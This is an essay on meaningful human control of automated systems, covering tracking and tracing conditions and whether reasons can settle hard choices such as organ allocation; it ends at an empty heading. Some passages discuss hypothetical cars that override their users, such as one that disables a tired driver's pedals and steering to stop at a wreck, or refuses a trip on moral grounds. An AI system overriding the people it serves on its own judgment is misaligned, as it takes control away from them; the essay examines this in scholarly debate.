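# Whether human reasons can fix the outcomes of automated decisions: underdetermination and meaningful human control

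## What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an automated system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers now apply it to self-driving cars, surgical robots and software that recommends whom to hire. On the most influential account, people have such control when the system responds to human reasons and at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

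Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives a case that makes the role of reasons look less simple. An AI system recommends giving a donor organ to patient A rather than patient B. The doctor who reviews the recommendation can defend it, perhaps by pointing to A's age or general health, but she could have defended a recommendation of B just as well. Even if she has all the facts and the software has no fault, it is unclear in what sense her reasons control who gets the organ.

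That depends on what control means here, and the people who first asked for it had a different worry.

### Origin in the weapons debate

Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, put the phrase "meaningful human control" into circulation in 2013. The UK government had assured Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and said this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that the government needed to spell out its promise, because someone always sets some of the mission's parameters, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and that alone is clearly not enough.

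Article 36's paper set three minimum requirements for each individual attack. Operators and planners must know about the target area, why the system has suggested a given object as a target, and what the weapon will do in that area. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 36 observed in a footnote that nobody can explain where the tipping point between the two lies. This problem is close to the doctor's, and finding the tipping point takes a moral judgement.

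Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing for delegates to a weapons convention in Geneva, explains why it is not enough to keep a human "in the loop", meaning somewhere in the decision cycle, which was many people's first answer to autonomous weapons. Someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is necessary for every shot but has no idea what is being shot at or why. The briefing also describes weapons already in service that search an area for a target feature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The commander chooses the area shortly before launch, and the weapon strikes the first object that fits, which might be a lorry or a school bus. Whatever control people have over such a weapon lies mostly in how they program the target description and how tightly they limit the area and the time.

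States accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" much more readily than a ban. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this was because the phrase left room for some autonomous functions, made sense to people without technical training, and let everyone avoid the old quarrel over how to define autonomy. But the phrase lost precision as it spread. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so it was unclear whether they meant control over whole weapon systems, their critical functions, or single strikes.

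### Guidance control

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, thought that policymakers and engineers were using the principle of meaningful human control without a detailed theory of what it meant. To develop one, they drew on the literature on free will, starting from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have ordinary causes. Compatibilists don't tie responsibility to a special human power to escape causation, so they don't have to say that responsibility disappears whenever a machine takes over part of a decision.

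The theory they borrowed comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control depends on the process that led the person to act, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it would recognise strong reasons to act differently and act on them. Kozlovski calls the first ability receptivity and the second reactivity. An agoraphobic man may see that someone in the street needs his help but stay indoors out of fear, in which case he is receptive to the reason but does not react to it. The test concerns how the actual mechanism is disposed to work in situations that never happen. It doesn't require that the person could have brought those situations about.

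The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza say that a person makes it their own by taking responsibility for it. This requires them to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of this, and to believe both on appropriate evidence. Brainwashing and subliminal persuasion don't meet this condition, even though a brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, because the reasons are someone else's.

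Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add an example that will matter for proposals to settle difficult cases by lot. Someone who knowingly decides an important question by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the result. The decision to rely on the coin can be entirely their own, even though how it lands doesn't respond to reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza applied their two conditions to mechanisms inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that if people act through a weapon or a piece of software, it belongs to the mechanism by which they act, and the conditions can apply to the people and the technology together. They call the adapted responsiveness condition "tracking" and the adapted ownership condition "tracing".

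### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or hardware separate the people from the effects. In the shorter formula of *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a system tracks a reason if and only if a change in that reason would have changed what the system does.

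The counterfactual form comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that you are watching Federer serve for the Wimbledon title against Nadal. You see him win and switch off. In fact it had started to rain while you were making coffee, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play resumes later and he wins again. Your belief that he is champion is true, and you had good grounds for it, but it hardly counts as knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick therefore requires more than a true belief in a proposition P. He adds two conditionals:

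- If P were not the case, the person would not believe P.
- If P were the case, the person would believe P.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a targeting system that mediates between a person and the world. The system must report children at the target if and only if they are present. Besides getting such facts right, it must follow the moral reasons of the people who use it. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour would then have to change too.

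Their best-known illustration is a program that tells photographs of huskies from wolves. In their telling, it sorts new pictures without fail, but turns out to have relied on the background, since most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. In the original experiment, however, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the program predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" everywhere else.

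The researchers tested whether people would notice that the program relied on the background rather than the animal. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Of 27 students, 10 trusted the program to work in the real world. After seeing an explanation of each prediction, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample was small, but more than a third of these trained students had been willing to rely on the program before they saw the explanations.

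The program tracks the right property only if it would answer "wolf" for a wolf on green grass and not for a husky in snow. A good score on pictures where wolves and snow appear together is no evidence that it would do either. The weapon that mistakes a school bus for a combat vehicle has the same defect, because it responds to engine heat instead of the property the commander cares about.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a probabilistic system can be responsive enough for meaningful human control, and they let the required degree of responsiveness depend on the system's purpose. A care robot should probably be more sensitive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Their account gives no numerical threshold, and a general theory could hardly supply one. But a system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, which requires evidence, and researchers have begun to look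 for measures. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for instance, combines questionnaires with data on how drivers behave in partially automated cars.

### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to respond to reasons at that moment. We still hold him responsible, because his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would drive. We would not hold him responsible if somebody had drugged his tea.

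With complex technology, responsibility can trace back from one person to another. Pilots rely on collision avoidance systems that steer the aircraft faster than they could. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. A pilot who skips this check may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent when it happened. If he met this duty and the fault lay in the system itself, responsibility may trace back to the designers, who have a duty to build systems that users can check.

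Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet two requirements. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one of the two requirements, and the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one meets the usual conditions of knowledge and control.

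An organisation can't close such a gap just by naming someone as responsible. Kozlovski discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 with a test driver on board. Declaring the driver responsible would not be enough to satisfy the condition, because the driver would also have needed suitable training and a system designed so that a person could act on that responsibility in practice. Kozlovski also notes that the framework is deliberately vague about how much a person must understand. Knowing how a system usually behaves may be enough, or the job may require expert knowledge of its inner logic. This difference matters a lot for the doctor with two patients, because knowing that the software is generally reliable doesn't tell her why it chose A.

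### What counts as the system, and whose reasons count

In this literature, "system" means the machine together with its physical and social setting. For a self-driving car, this includes the vehicle, the people in it, the roads, the traffic laws and the institutions behind them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians might still be under meaningful human control if engineers gave it a separate lane. In the organ case, the system would include the hospital, its allocation policy and whoever wrote that policy.

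The reasons that a system tracks may be those of designers, programmers or legislators rather than of the person using it. A car that obeys the speed limit against its passenger's wishes is responding to the lawmakers' reasons, which are still human reasons. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) interprets the account just as broadly, so that when many people build and run a system, only some of them need to meet the conditions.

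Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander might know that a weapon can't comply with the laws of armed conflict and use it anyway, for military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that both conditions hold in this case, because the weapon does what she wants for the reasons she has, and she is plainly culpable. This seems right about the commander, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the *relevant moral* reasons, because her reasons should not have counted.

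The trouble comes partly from the word "reason", which, as Kozlovski observes, writers on meaningful human control use for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values. They also use it for considerations that are much closer to the action in some cases than in others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, worked out the tracking condition for dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or a computer can drive. A driver's intention to brake now is one sort of reason and the plan to get home safely is another, and a car might handle every braking manoeuvre well and still not get the driver home safely.

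A separate, older distinction is between normative reasons, which really favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which a person in fact acts. The considerations that favour patient A are normative reasons for giving A the organ. If the doctor signs only because of the software's verdict, that verdict is her motivating reason. The commander's wish for an advantage motivated her attack but did not justify it.

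Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, and that tracking the wrong kind is morally problematic. He also recognizes that tracking normative reasons may not show who is responsible. On many consequentialist theories, roughly, whatever would make the world better is a reason for anyone to act. If normative reasons belong to everyone in this way, they don't pick out a particular person. Baum and colleagues answer that many of these reasons depend on a person's role. A supervisor has reasons concerning her own students that a stranger lacks, and the same seems true of a doctor and her patients.

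Kozlovski raises a different objection. It seems sensible for a car to refuse when its owner wants to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. But if a gambling addict wants to take his child's college fund to the casino, many people would think the car was overstepping if it refused to drive him, even though the trip is a terrible idea. So a system should apparently sometimes defer to what a person wants, and neither kind of reason suits every purpose. The organ case depends mainly on normative reasons, since the doctor is asking which patient the considerations really favour.

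According to Kozlovski, tracking requires a self-driving car to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other, and determine from them what to do. Software for allocating organs might identify the reasons very well and weigh them fairly well, but the reasons might still not favour one patient over another.

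## How reasons can fail to settle a choice

Explaining how reasons could fail to favour either patient requires an account of how reasons favour any option. Kozlovski uses comparativism, the view that a choice is rational because of how the reasons for and against the options compare in strength. The philosopher Ruth Chang defends this view in *Comparativism* (2016) and argues that it holds whatever moral theory one prefers. A utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about which reasons count, but in her view both must explain what made a choice rational by making a comparison.

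A comparison also needs a standard, which Chang calls the "covering consideration". When people say that sushi is better than pizza, they mean that it is better in some respect, such as taste or health. For the two patients, the standard might be expected medical benefit, fairness to whoever has waited longest, or some combination. A doctor and a hospital manager who use different standards may disagree about the patients even if they agree on all the facts. That is a separate problem, so suppose that everyone has settled on the same standard.

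There then seem to be three possibilities. If A is better, the doctor should choose A, and if B is better, she should choose B. If they are equally good, she may pick either and could rationally toss a coin. Kozlovski is interested in cases that fit none of the three.

Jian (2025) criticises comparativism in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, drawing on psychological research which finds that what people compare an option with can distort their judgement of it. A doctor might think less of B's case because she has just read A's. This is good grounds for distrusting some comparisons, but it doesn't show whether the reasons themselves favour A.

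### Raz's basic belief

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that reasons usually narrow a person's options without settling which one to choose. Most of the time, he held, people have several "eligible" options, meaning that it would accord with reason to choose any of them and would not be against reason to pass any one of them over. Raz called this "the basic belief". Bridges (2023), in *Beyond Rationalism*, explains that so plain an observation deserved a name because it conflicts with the view that people typically do something because they think the strongest reason supports it. Raz (1999), in *Incommensurability and agency*, concluded that reasons alone can't explain what people want.

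Raz's best-known example is a person who must choose, irrevocably, between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If neither is better, Raz says, nobody could seriously suggest that the two have exactly the same value. This sounds right, since exact equality between two lives that differ in almost everything would be a remarkable coincidence. But it isn't much of an argument, and someone could reply that one career is better and we just can't tell which.

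### The small improvement argument

The usual argument against equality goes back at least to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) gives a version about dessert, in which the only standard is how good something tastes to you right now. You try a slice of apple pie and a bowl of lemon sorbet. Both are delicious, in very different ways, and neither tastes better to you. Then you add whipped cream to the pie. The argument runs as follows:

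1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream is better than the pie without it.
3. The pie with cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. So the pie and the sorbet are not equally good.
5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet, not worse, and not equally good.

The fourth step relies on the principle that if two things are equally good by some standard, either can replace the other in any comparison by that standard. Suppose the plain pie and the sorbet are equally good. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie, so it must also be better than the sorbet. But this contradicts the third premise, so the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally good.

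Weight works in the same way. If two suitcases weigh exactly the same, adding a pair of socks to one makes it the heavier one, and if it doesn't, they never weighed the same. A small addition to one side breaks an exact tie, but it doesn't seem to change whatever relation holds between the pie and the sorbet.

The improvement has to be large enough to notice. If the cream's effect falls within the taster's margin of error, Chang adds a second dollop and a pinch of cinnamon. The change must also be an improvement by the standard used in the original comparison. Some earlier versions of the argument added a dollar or a beach holiday to one option, which may have had no bearing on that comparison.

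The doctor could run the same test. Suppose she learns that A's general health is slightly better than the file indicated. If A and B had been exactly tied, this would settle the choice in A's favour. So if she could still defend choosing B just as well as choosing A, they were not exactly tied.

The first and third premises are easier to dispute than the second, which hardly anyone rejects. Gustafsson (2013) holds that the argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate, in which case we can't assert that the pie is not better than the sorbet. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises the related objection that the argument can't distinguish options that are impossible to compare from options that are hard to rank because "better than" is vague. Someone who believes in a hidden best option will say that one of these two premises is false, because either the pie or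 the sorbet was already better, or they were exactly equal and the cream made the difference.

Raleigh objects to the inference instead, and shows that we can run it in reverse. If we assume that one of the three ordinary relations must always hold, and keep the judgements about the desserts, it follows that "equally good" does not carry over from one pair to the next as the fourth step requires. Raleigh thinks that we can't use the argument to decide which assumption to give up unless we have an independent reason to prefer one. There may well be one, because the principle about equality is close to what "equally good" means, whereas the assumption that one of the three relations always holds looks more like a habit we acquired from comparing weights and lengths.

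Raz and Chang both accept the conclusion but disagree about what it shows. Chang cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter (2016) suggesting that people do make this pattern of judgements. This weakens the suspicion that philosophers invented the pattern, although the judgements could still be wrong.

### Ignorance, missing units and incomparability

A hard choice is one that would still be difficult if we knew everything relevant, including what matters and how much. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests this as a test of whether a choice is difficult only because the chooser doesn't know enough, which is most people's first explanation. An investor who can't decide between two stocks doesn't face a hard choice, since she would buy the one with the higher return if she knew which it was. Someone who can't decide between giving to Save the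 Children and giving to Greenpeace may also just be ignorant, in this case about whether a child's life or the oceans matter more.

Chang uses dessert as an example because nobody knows better than you how something tastes to you now, so missing information can't explain why your reasons don't settle the choice. She makes the same point with a medical condition whose treatment leaves you with either severe pain for a week or a moderate headache for a year. You are the authority on which is less painful, and you might reasonably judge that neither is less painful than the other and that they aren't equally painful.

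The doctor has no such authority over her patients' prospects. Chang answers that people deciding what to do need only practical certainty, which is enough confidence given what is at stake. You can be practically certain that you turned off the kitchen lights, but you need far more confidence that you didn't leave your baby in a hot car. She thinks we can sometimes be practically certain that two options aren't equal and that neither is better. But she accepts that higher stakes make such certainty harder to reach, which counts against a quick verdict in the organ case. If a patient may die, a doctor who believes her reasons don't settle the choice should first suspect that she has missed something.

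Incommensurability is the lack of a common unit, which is different from ignorance. A choice between incommensurable options can be easy. No unit measures both the pleasure of apple pie and the value of a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement obviously contributes more to a good life. Kozlovski points out that there is no unit of justice either, yet rejecting immigrants because of their names is less just than setting fair quotas. But a choice can stay open in this way only if no precise common unit measures everything that matters, because with such a unit one option would score higher or the two would be equal.

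Incomparability is stronger. Two options are incomparable by some standard if no positive relation of any kind holds between them. Chang denies that this explains hard choices. When options are equally good, a rational person picks one at random because she has concluded from her reasons that they are equal. When options are incomparable, she has no conclusion to act on, and in Chang's view whatever she does next is not an exercise of reason. But people do exercise reason when they choose careers and places to live, so Chang concludes that the options in these choices must be comparable.

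This argument depends on the assumption that rational choice requires a comparison, which Raz rejected. *Are hard choices cases of incomparability?* presents him as the best philosophical defender of the view that a choice is justified so long as no alternative is better, and objects that the view treats all practical reasoning like the law. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that even a comparativist can accept justified choices between incomparable options. Raz's view seems to fit the doctor, who needs to be able to say that no other patient had a better claim. That could be true whether or not A and B are comparable.

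Underdetermination is the broadest of these ideas apart from ignorance. It means only that the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the two are equal, and it leaves open why. This is harder to see because the literature uses similar terms in different ways. Raz and Broome call underdetermined options "incommensurate", while Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, calls options "incommensurable" if neither is better and a small improvement in one wouldn't make it better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for values that have no common measure and "incomparable" for options of which neither seems at least as good as the other.

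### Raz: incomplete values

Raz traced underdetermination to the values themselves. According to Kozlovski's summary, he thought that the definition of a value can be incomplete, leaving open exactly how the different criteria contribute to it. For instance, security and artistic fulfilment both contribute to a good career, but there may be no fact about how much of one makes up for how much of the other. If there isn't, even someone who knew everything could not find an answer.

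A person in this position can go by what she wants. In Raz's example, she is choosing between a pear and a banana, and reason permits either. Raz didn't think that wanting the pear is a reason to have it, but he thought the want can make sense of taking it. Chang objects that if the want was relevant from the start, the comparison should already have included it. In that case the pear may have been better all along, and appealing to the want again counts it twice. If the want wasn't relevant, bringing it in now turns the choice into a different one.

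Raz's view implies that once software has excluded the ineligible options, more information won't help it choose. Reason would permit any of the remaining options, so something other than reasons would have to determine which one the software selects. A person's wants can do this, but software has no such wants unless somebody supplies them.

### Chang: a fourth relation

Chang believes that options in a hard choice are comparable, and that one option can be on a par with another as well as better, worse or equal. She explains parity by asking whether the difference in value between two options favours one of them, and whether it has any size.

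| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is its size greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

The difference in taste between lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. The sorbet is tart and refreshing and the pie is sweet and comforting, so they differ a good deal in taste, but the difference doesn't favour either.

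According to Chang, two options are on a par if they are very different in quality and yet in the same neighbourhood overall. A thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a large slice of pie, so the two aren't in the same neighbourhood. Parity also doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie. She accepts that her two conditions are imprecise and that people can dispute where a neighbourhood ends, which would seriously limit anyone who wanted to program a system to recognise parity.

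Boot doubts that parity would change anything in practice, since reason would still underdetermine the choice, just as it does on Raz's view. Chang answers that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them and so give herself a new reason for it. If she is right, a machine can't get past parity by collecting more data or refining its definitions, because there is nothing wrong with the data or the definitions. Goodman concludes that a system has to wait for a commitment, which only people can make. Chang's own theory is a little more permissive, because it also allows people to "drift" into an option without committing themselves. On her view, parity alone doesn't make it irrational to act without a commitment, although nobody would then have stood behind the result.

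### Broome: vagueness

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome thinks that "better than" is vague, and that this explains all the cases in which neither option seems better, so there is no need for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. He compares it to "redder than". If a reddish orange is compared with colours ranging from pure red to bluish purple, the colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those near the purple end are definitely not. It is unclear whether some colours in between are redder, because "redder than" is vague.

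He analyses vagueness using "sharpenings", the precise meanings that one could legitimately give to a vague word. A statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. In a hard choice, A is better than B on some sharpenings but not on others, so A is neither definitely better than B nor definitely not better.

Broome used to support this view with his "collapsing principle". Roughly, if X is definitely not better than Y, and we can't definitely say that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts that this is not always true. The philosopher Luke Elson imagined a traveller who prefers large countries to all others for a holiday and cares about nothing else. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not better than France, but we can't definitely say that France is not better than Ireland.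 The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome considers the example contrived and thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but he no longer rests his conclusion on it.

His main argument now concerns a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who could stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student has a fairly safe route on the first day and decides to stay. By the next day only a dangerous route remains, and he takes it. Neither decision looks wrong on its own, but he makes the dangerous journey when he could have made the safer one, which was definitely better.

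If staying is definitely neither better nor worse than either journey, nor equal to it, both decisions were permissible and it is hard to say what went wrong. If the comparison is vague instead, then on every sharpening either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. One of his two decisions was therefore definitely a mistake, though we normally can't say which. Software that handles cases one at a time could likewise give a series of answers that are each defensible but together make no sense.

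Chang objects that vagueness would make hard choices too easy. If it is merely indeterminate which option is better, she argues, it is always rational to resolve the matter arbitrarily, and that doesn't fit a choice between two careers. On Broome's view, however, neither option need be definitely permissible when it is indeterminate which is better. In a choice between staying and taking a journey, staying becomes less permissible as the journey gets better. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, presents a formal model that allows for both vagueness and other kinds of underdetermination, so Chang and Broome may each be right about some cases.

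If Broome is right, a machine needs a more precise standard. "Medical benefit" might mean the number of years that a transplant adds or the chance that the patient survives the first year, and A might rank higher on one reading and B on the other. The vague standard doesn't determine which reading to choose, but once somebody has chosen one, the software can apply it. Elson argues in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* that if underdetermination is vagueness, it has no substantial implications for human agency, except perhaps a limited one if our reasons come from our desires. He also argues that Raz and Chang have drawn far too much from it.

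### Epistemicism: a best option that nobody can know

Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, agree that words like "bald" have borderline cases but think that each case has a definite answer. As a man loses his hair, the loss of one particular hair makes him bald, but no investigation could tell us which hair. If "better than" is vague in this way, either one patient has the better claim to the organ or the two are exactly tied. We will never know which, even with complete medical files and a perfect grasp of the concepts.

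Many people find it incredible that baldness could depend on a single hair, but the other theories also have sharp boundaries unless their defenders add something. If you keep improving the pie, at some point it stops being on a par with the sorbet and becomes better. Chang's theory seems to imply an exact point where this happens, and Broome's seems to imply one where "borderline" turns into "definitely better", and neither point is easier to find than the hair.

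Epistemicism would also count against parity directly. If two musicians with very different styles fall just on either side of the unknowable line between creative and not creative, the one who is creative is more creative than the other. They are therefore not on a par, however hard they are to compare.

Looking for more information can cure ordinary ignorance, such as a missing test result, but this kind of ignorance remains when all the information is in. The software might choose the better patient by luck, and nobody could ever check. This fits badly with the requirement that a system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. The reasons would settle the choice, but in a way that neither the software nor the doctor could use.

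### How common such choices are

Raz claimed that reasons leave people with several eligible options most of the time. Kozlovski likewise calls underdetermination "common and widespread", and gives examples from the literature that range from choosing between coffee and tea to deciding on an operation that would prolong a patient's life but cause severe pain. He concludes, however, that researchers still need to establish how widespread it is and what it means for real AI systems, ideally with case studies. The examples show that hard choices can arise at any level of importance, but we can't use them to estimate what proportion of choices are hard, because they were picked for being hard.

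Goodman argues that these choices might arise far more often than we think, because they depend on how the options relate rather than on how much is at stake, and there is no obvious way to predict when one will arise. This gives us reason to be uncertain about how common they are, and they could also be rare.

A better argument is that hard choices could be rare among all possible comparisons and still common among final decisions, because people rule out the clearly worse options first. Elson observes that house hunters typically end up with several homes that beat all the others but not each other, such as a smaller place near work, a bigger one further away and one that needs repairs. Most pairs of houses on the market may be easy to rank, but the last few candidates are likely to be close in overall value and different in kind. The same could easily happen with patients on a waiting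 list or applicants for a job, so the final decisions that people ask software to help with could often be hard ones.

The number of hard choices also depends on the standard used to compare options. A hospital that considers only expected years of life will face few hard choices, because it can compare options in the same unit. It will face more if it also considers need and fairness.

Researchers could get some evidence by giving transplant doctors pairs of realistic cases and asking which patient in each pair has the better claim. For pairs the doctors couldn't rank, the researchers would slightly improve one patient's prospects and ask again. If the doctors still couldn't rank many of these pairs, exact ties would be an unlikely explanation. But the doctors might be missing something or applying a vague standard, and researchers couldn't tell which from the answers alone.

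## Whether a system can respond to reasons that do not settle the matter

Suppose the allocation software has found every consideration that bears on the two patients and weighed each correctly, and the considerations together favour neither A nor B. The software still has to recommend someone. Kozlovski argues that existing work on the tracking condition doesn't explain how it could make that recommendation in response to reasons.

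Besides identifying and weighing the reasons, he holds, a system must decide on the basis of all of them together, and not by a random or arbitrary process. We can set out the difficulty as follows:

1. A system tracks the relevant reasons only if its output rests on their overall balance.
2. In some choices, the balance shows neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good.
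3. The system gives a single output in these choices anyway.
4. So something other than the balance of reasons selects that output.
5. So the system doesn't track reasons in these choices, unless tracking allows something else to make the selection.

Kozlovski calls this a "critical gap" in the framework and leaves the remedy to future research. His evidence is that three proposals for putting the tracking condition into practice do not cover the doctor's case.

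### Limiting which reasons count

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that systems should track only normative reasons. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one, and a system that followed her beliefs would repeat her mistake.

His main argument comes from the theory of responsibility behind the tracking condition. A drug addict has motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. If control only required her to respond to motivating reasons, she would be in control of her drug use. She lacks control because she can't act on her good reasons to stop. So the theory must be about normative reasons, and a tracking condition that depends on the theory for its plausibility must be about them too.

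Kozlovski objects that the gambling addict's car should perhaps take him to the casino even though his reasons for going are bad. But Veluwenkamp could reply that the car has a good reason to take him, because he is an adult who has asked to go somewhere and the decision is his. Acting on that reason doesn't imply that the trip is a good idea. This reply answers the objection, but the car must now weigh respect for the passenger against the interests of his child, and these may not settle what it should do.

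Kozlovski's more serious objection is that normative reasons themselves often leave a choice open. The person choosing between law and the clarinet may have no false beliefs or bad motives. Even if the doctor's thinking contained no mistakes, she would still have good reasons to choose A and good reasons to choose B. Veluwenkamp wanted to establish which kind of reason a system should track, and he can be right about that without being able to tell her which option to choose.

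Another way to limit the reasons is by subject. Engineers already define an "operational design domain" for a self-driving car, meaning the conditions in which its automation should work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed in 2022 that engineers should also define a moral domain with explicit boundaries. In Kozlovski's illustration, the car must not drive onto lawns except in an emergency, and must not evaluate reasons concerning the passenger's destination. It therefore avoids the neighbour's flower bed and takes the gambler to the casino without judging anyone's motives.

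Kozlovski replies, correctly, that the reasons inside the boundaries can still fail to settle a choice. Excluding reasons can also make a hard choice easy, as when a hospital considers only expected years of life, but the hospital then ignores things that matter, such as how long each patient has waited. Whoever drew the boundary has decided between many pairs of patients in advance, perhaps without realising it. If the boundary excludes only irrelevant considerations, the choice between A and B is as hard as before.

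### Ordering the reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest ordering reasons on a "proximity scale". A driver's intention to steer right is a proximal reason, because it is simple and close in time to what the car does. Her plan to get home is more distal, and the norms and values of her society are more distal still. Several of these reasons can explain the same movement. The car may steer right because she wants to leave the motorway, and she may want to leave it to get an early night before work.

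They give two simple rules that a car might follow:

1. Act on a proximal reason if and only if no more distal reason conflicts with it.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, act on the most proximal.

In their illustration, Lucy is driving home on a foggy winter night. She distrusts the autopilot and takes the wheel, and the car lets her because this doesn't conflict with any more distal reason. Then the car detects a wreck in her lane that she hasn't seen. Her intention to drive straight on now conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car cuts the engine and steers around the wreck.

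The same rules have a less welcome result for her neighbour John, whose car is driving itself when it reaches the wreck. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disables the pedals and the steering wheel, pulls over and calls the emergency services. It does this because the duty to rescue is more distal than John's plan to go home.

Kozlovski accepts that the scale could in principle resolve hard choices if each reason's "proximity value" were a cardinal score, a number that measures how much the reason counts. Any reason's score would then be higher than, lower than or equal to any other's. But the designers would have to invent a common unit for reasons that may not have one.

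His objection therefore depends on treating proximity as a measure of weight, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mostly describe it as a way of ordering reasons by how close they are to the action in time and how simple they are. They say that proximity is "not meant to be an absolute value" and that only the relative position of reasons matters. They give the example of a vehicle on Mars that responds to its operator's steering about 14 minutes late, and say the delay doesn't affect the scale because the reasons stay in the same order. We can put reasons in this order without deciding which matter more.

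The two rules need only an ordering of reasons, although some of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's wording does suggest Kozlovski's reading. They call for "an appropriate unit of measure" to identify reasons, and they call proximity a magnitude. The first rule, not the scale, gives distal reasons priority, however slight those reasons are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that designers could write different rules, for example to give drivers more freedom.

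The scale still doesn't help the doctor, even if we don't assume any scores. Suppose A would gain more years of life and B has waited longer. Both considerations belong to the hospital's policy and are about equally far from the act of allocating the organ. Neither is more distal, so the first rule allows both, and neither is more proximal, so the second rule doesn't choose between them. Even if one were slightly more distal, that would be a strange basis for deciding who gets a liver. So Kozlovski is right that the proposal leaves hard choices open, although his objection to cardinal scores doesn't apply to the proposal as written.

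He also finds a hint of underdetermination in their remark that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. This is weak evidence, because reasonable people also disagree when one of them has missed the right answer or when they are using different standards.

### Putting numbers on the reasons

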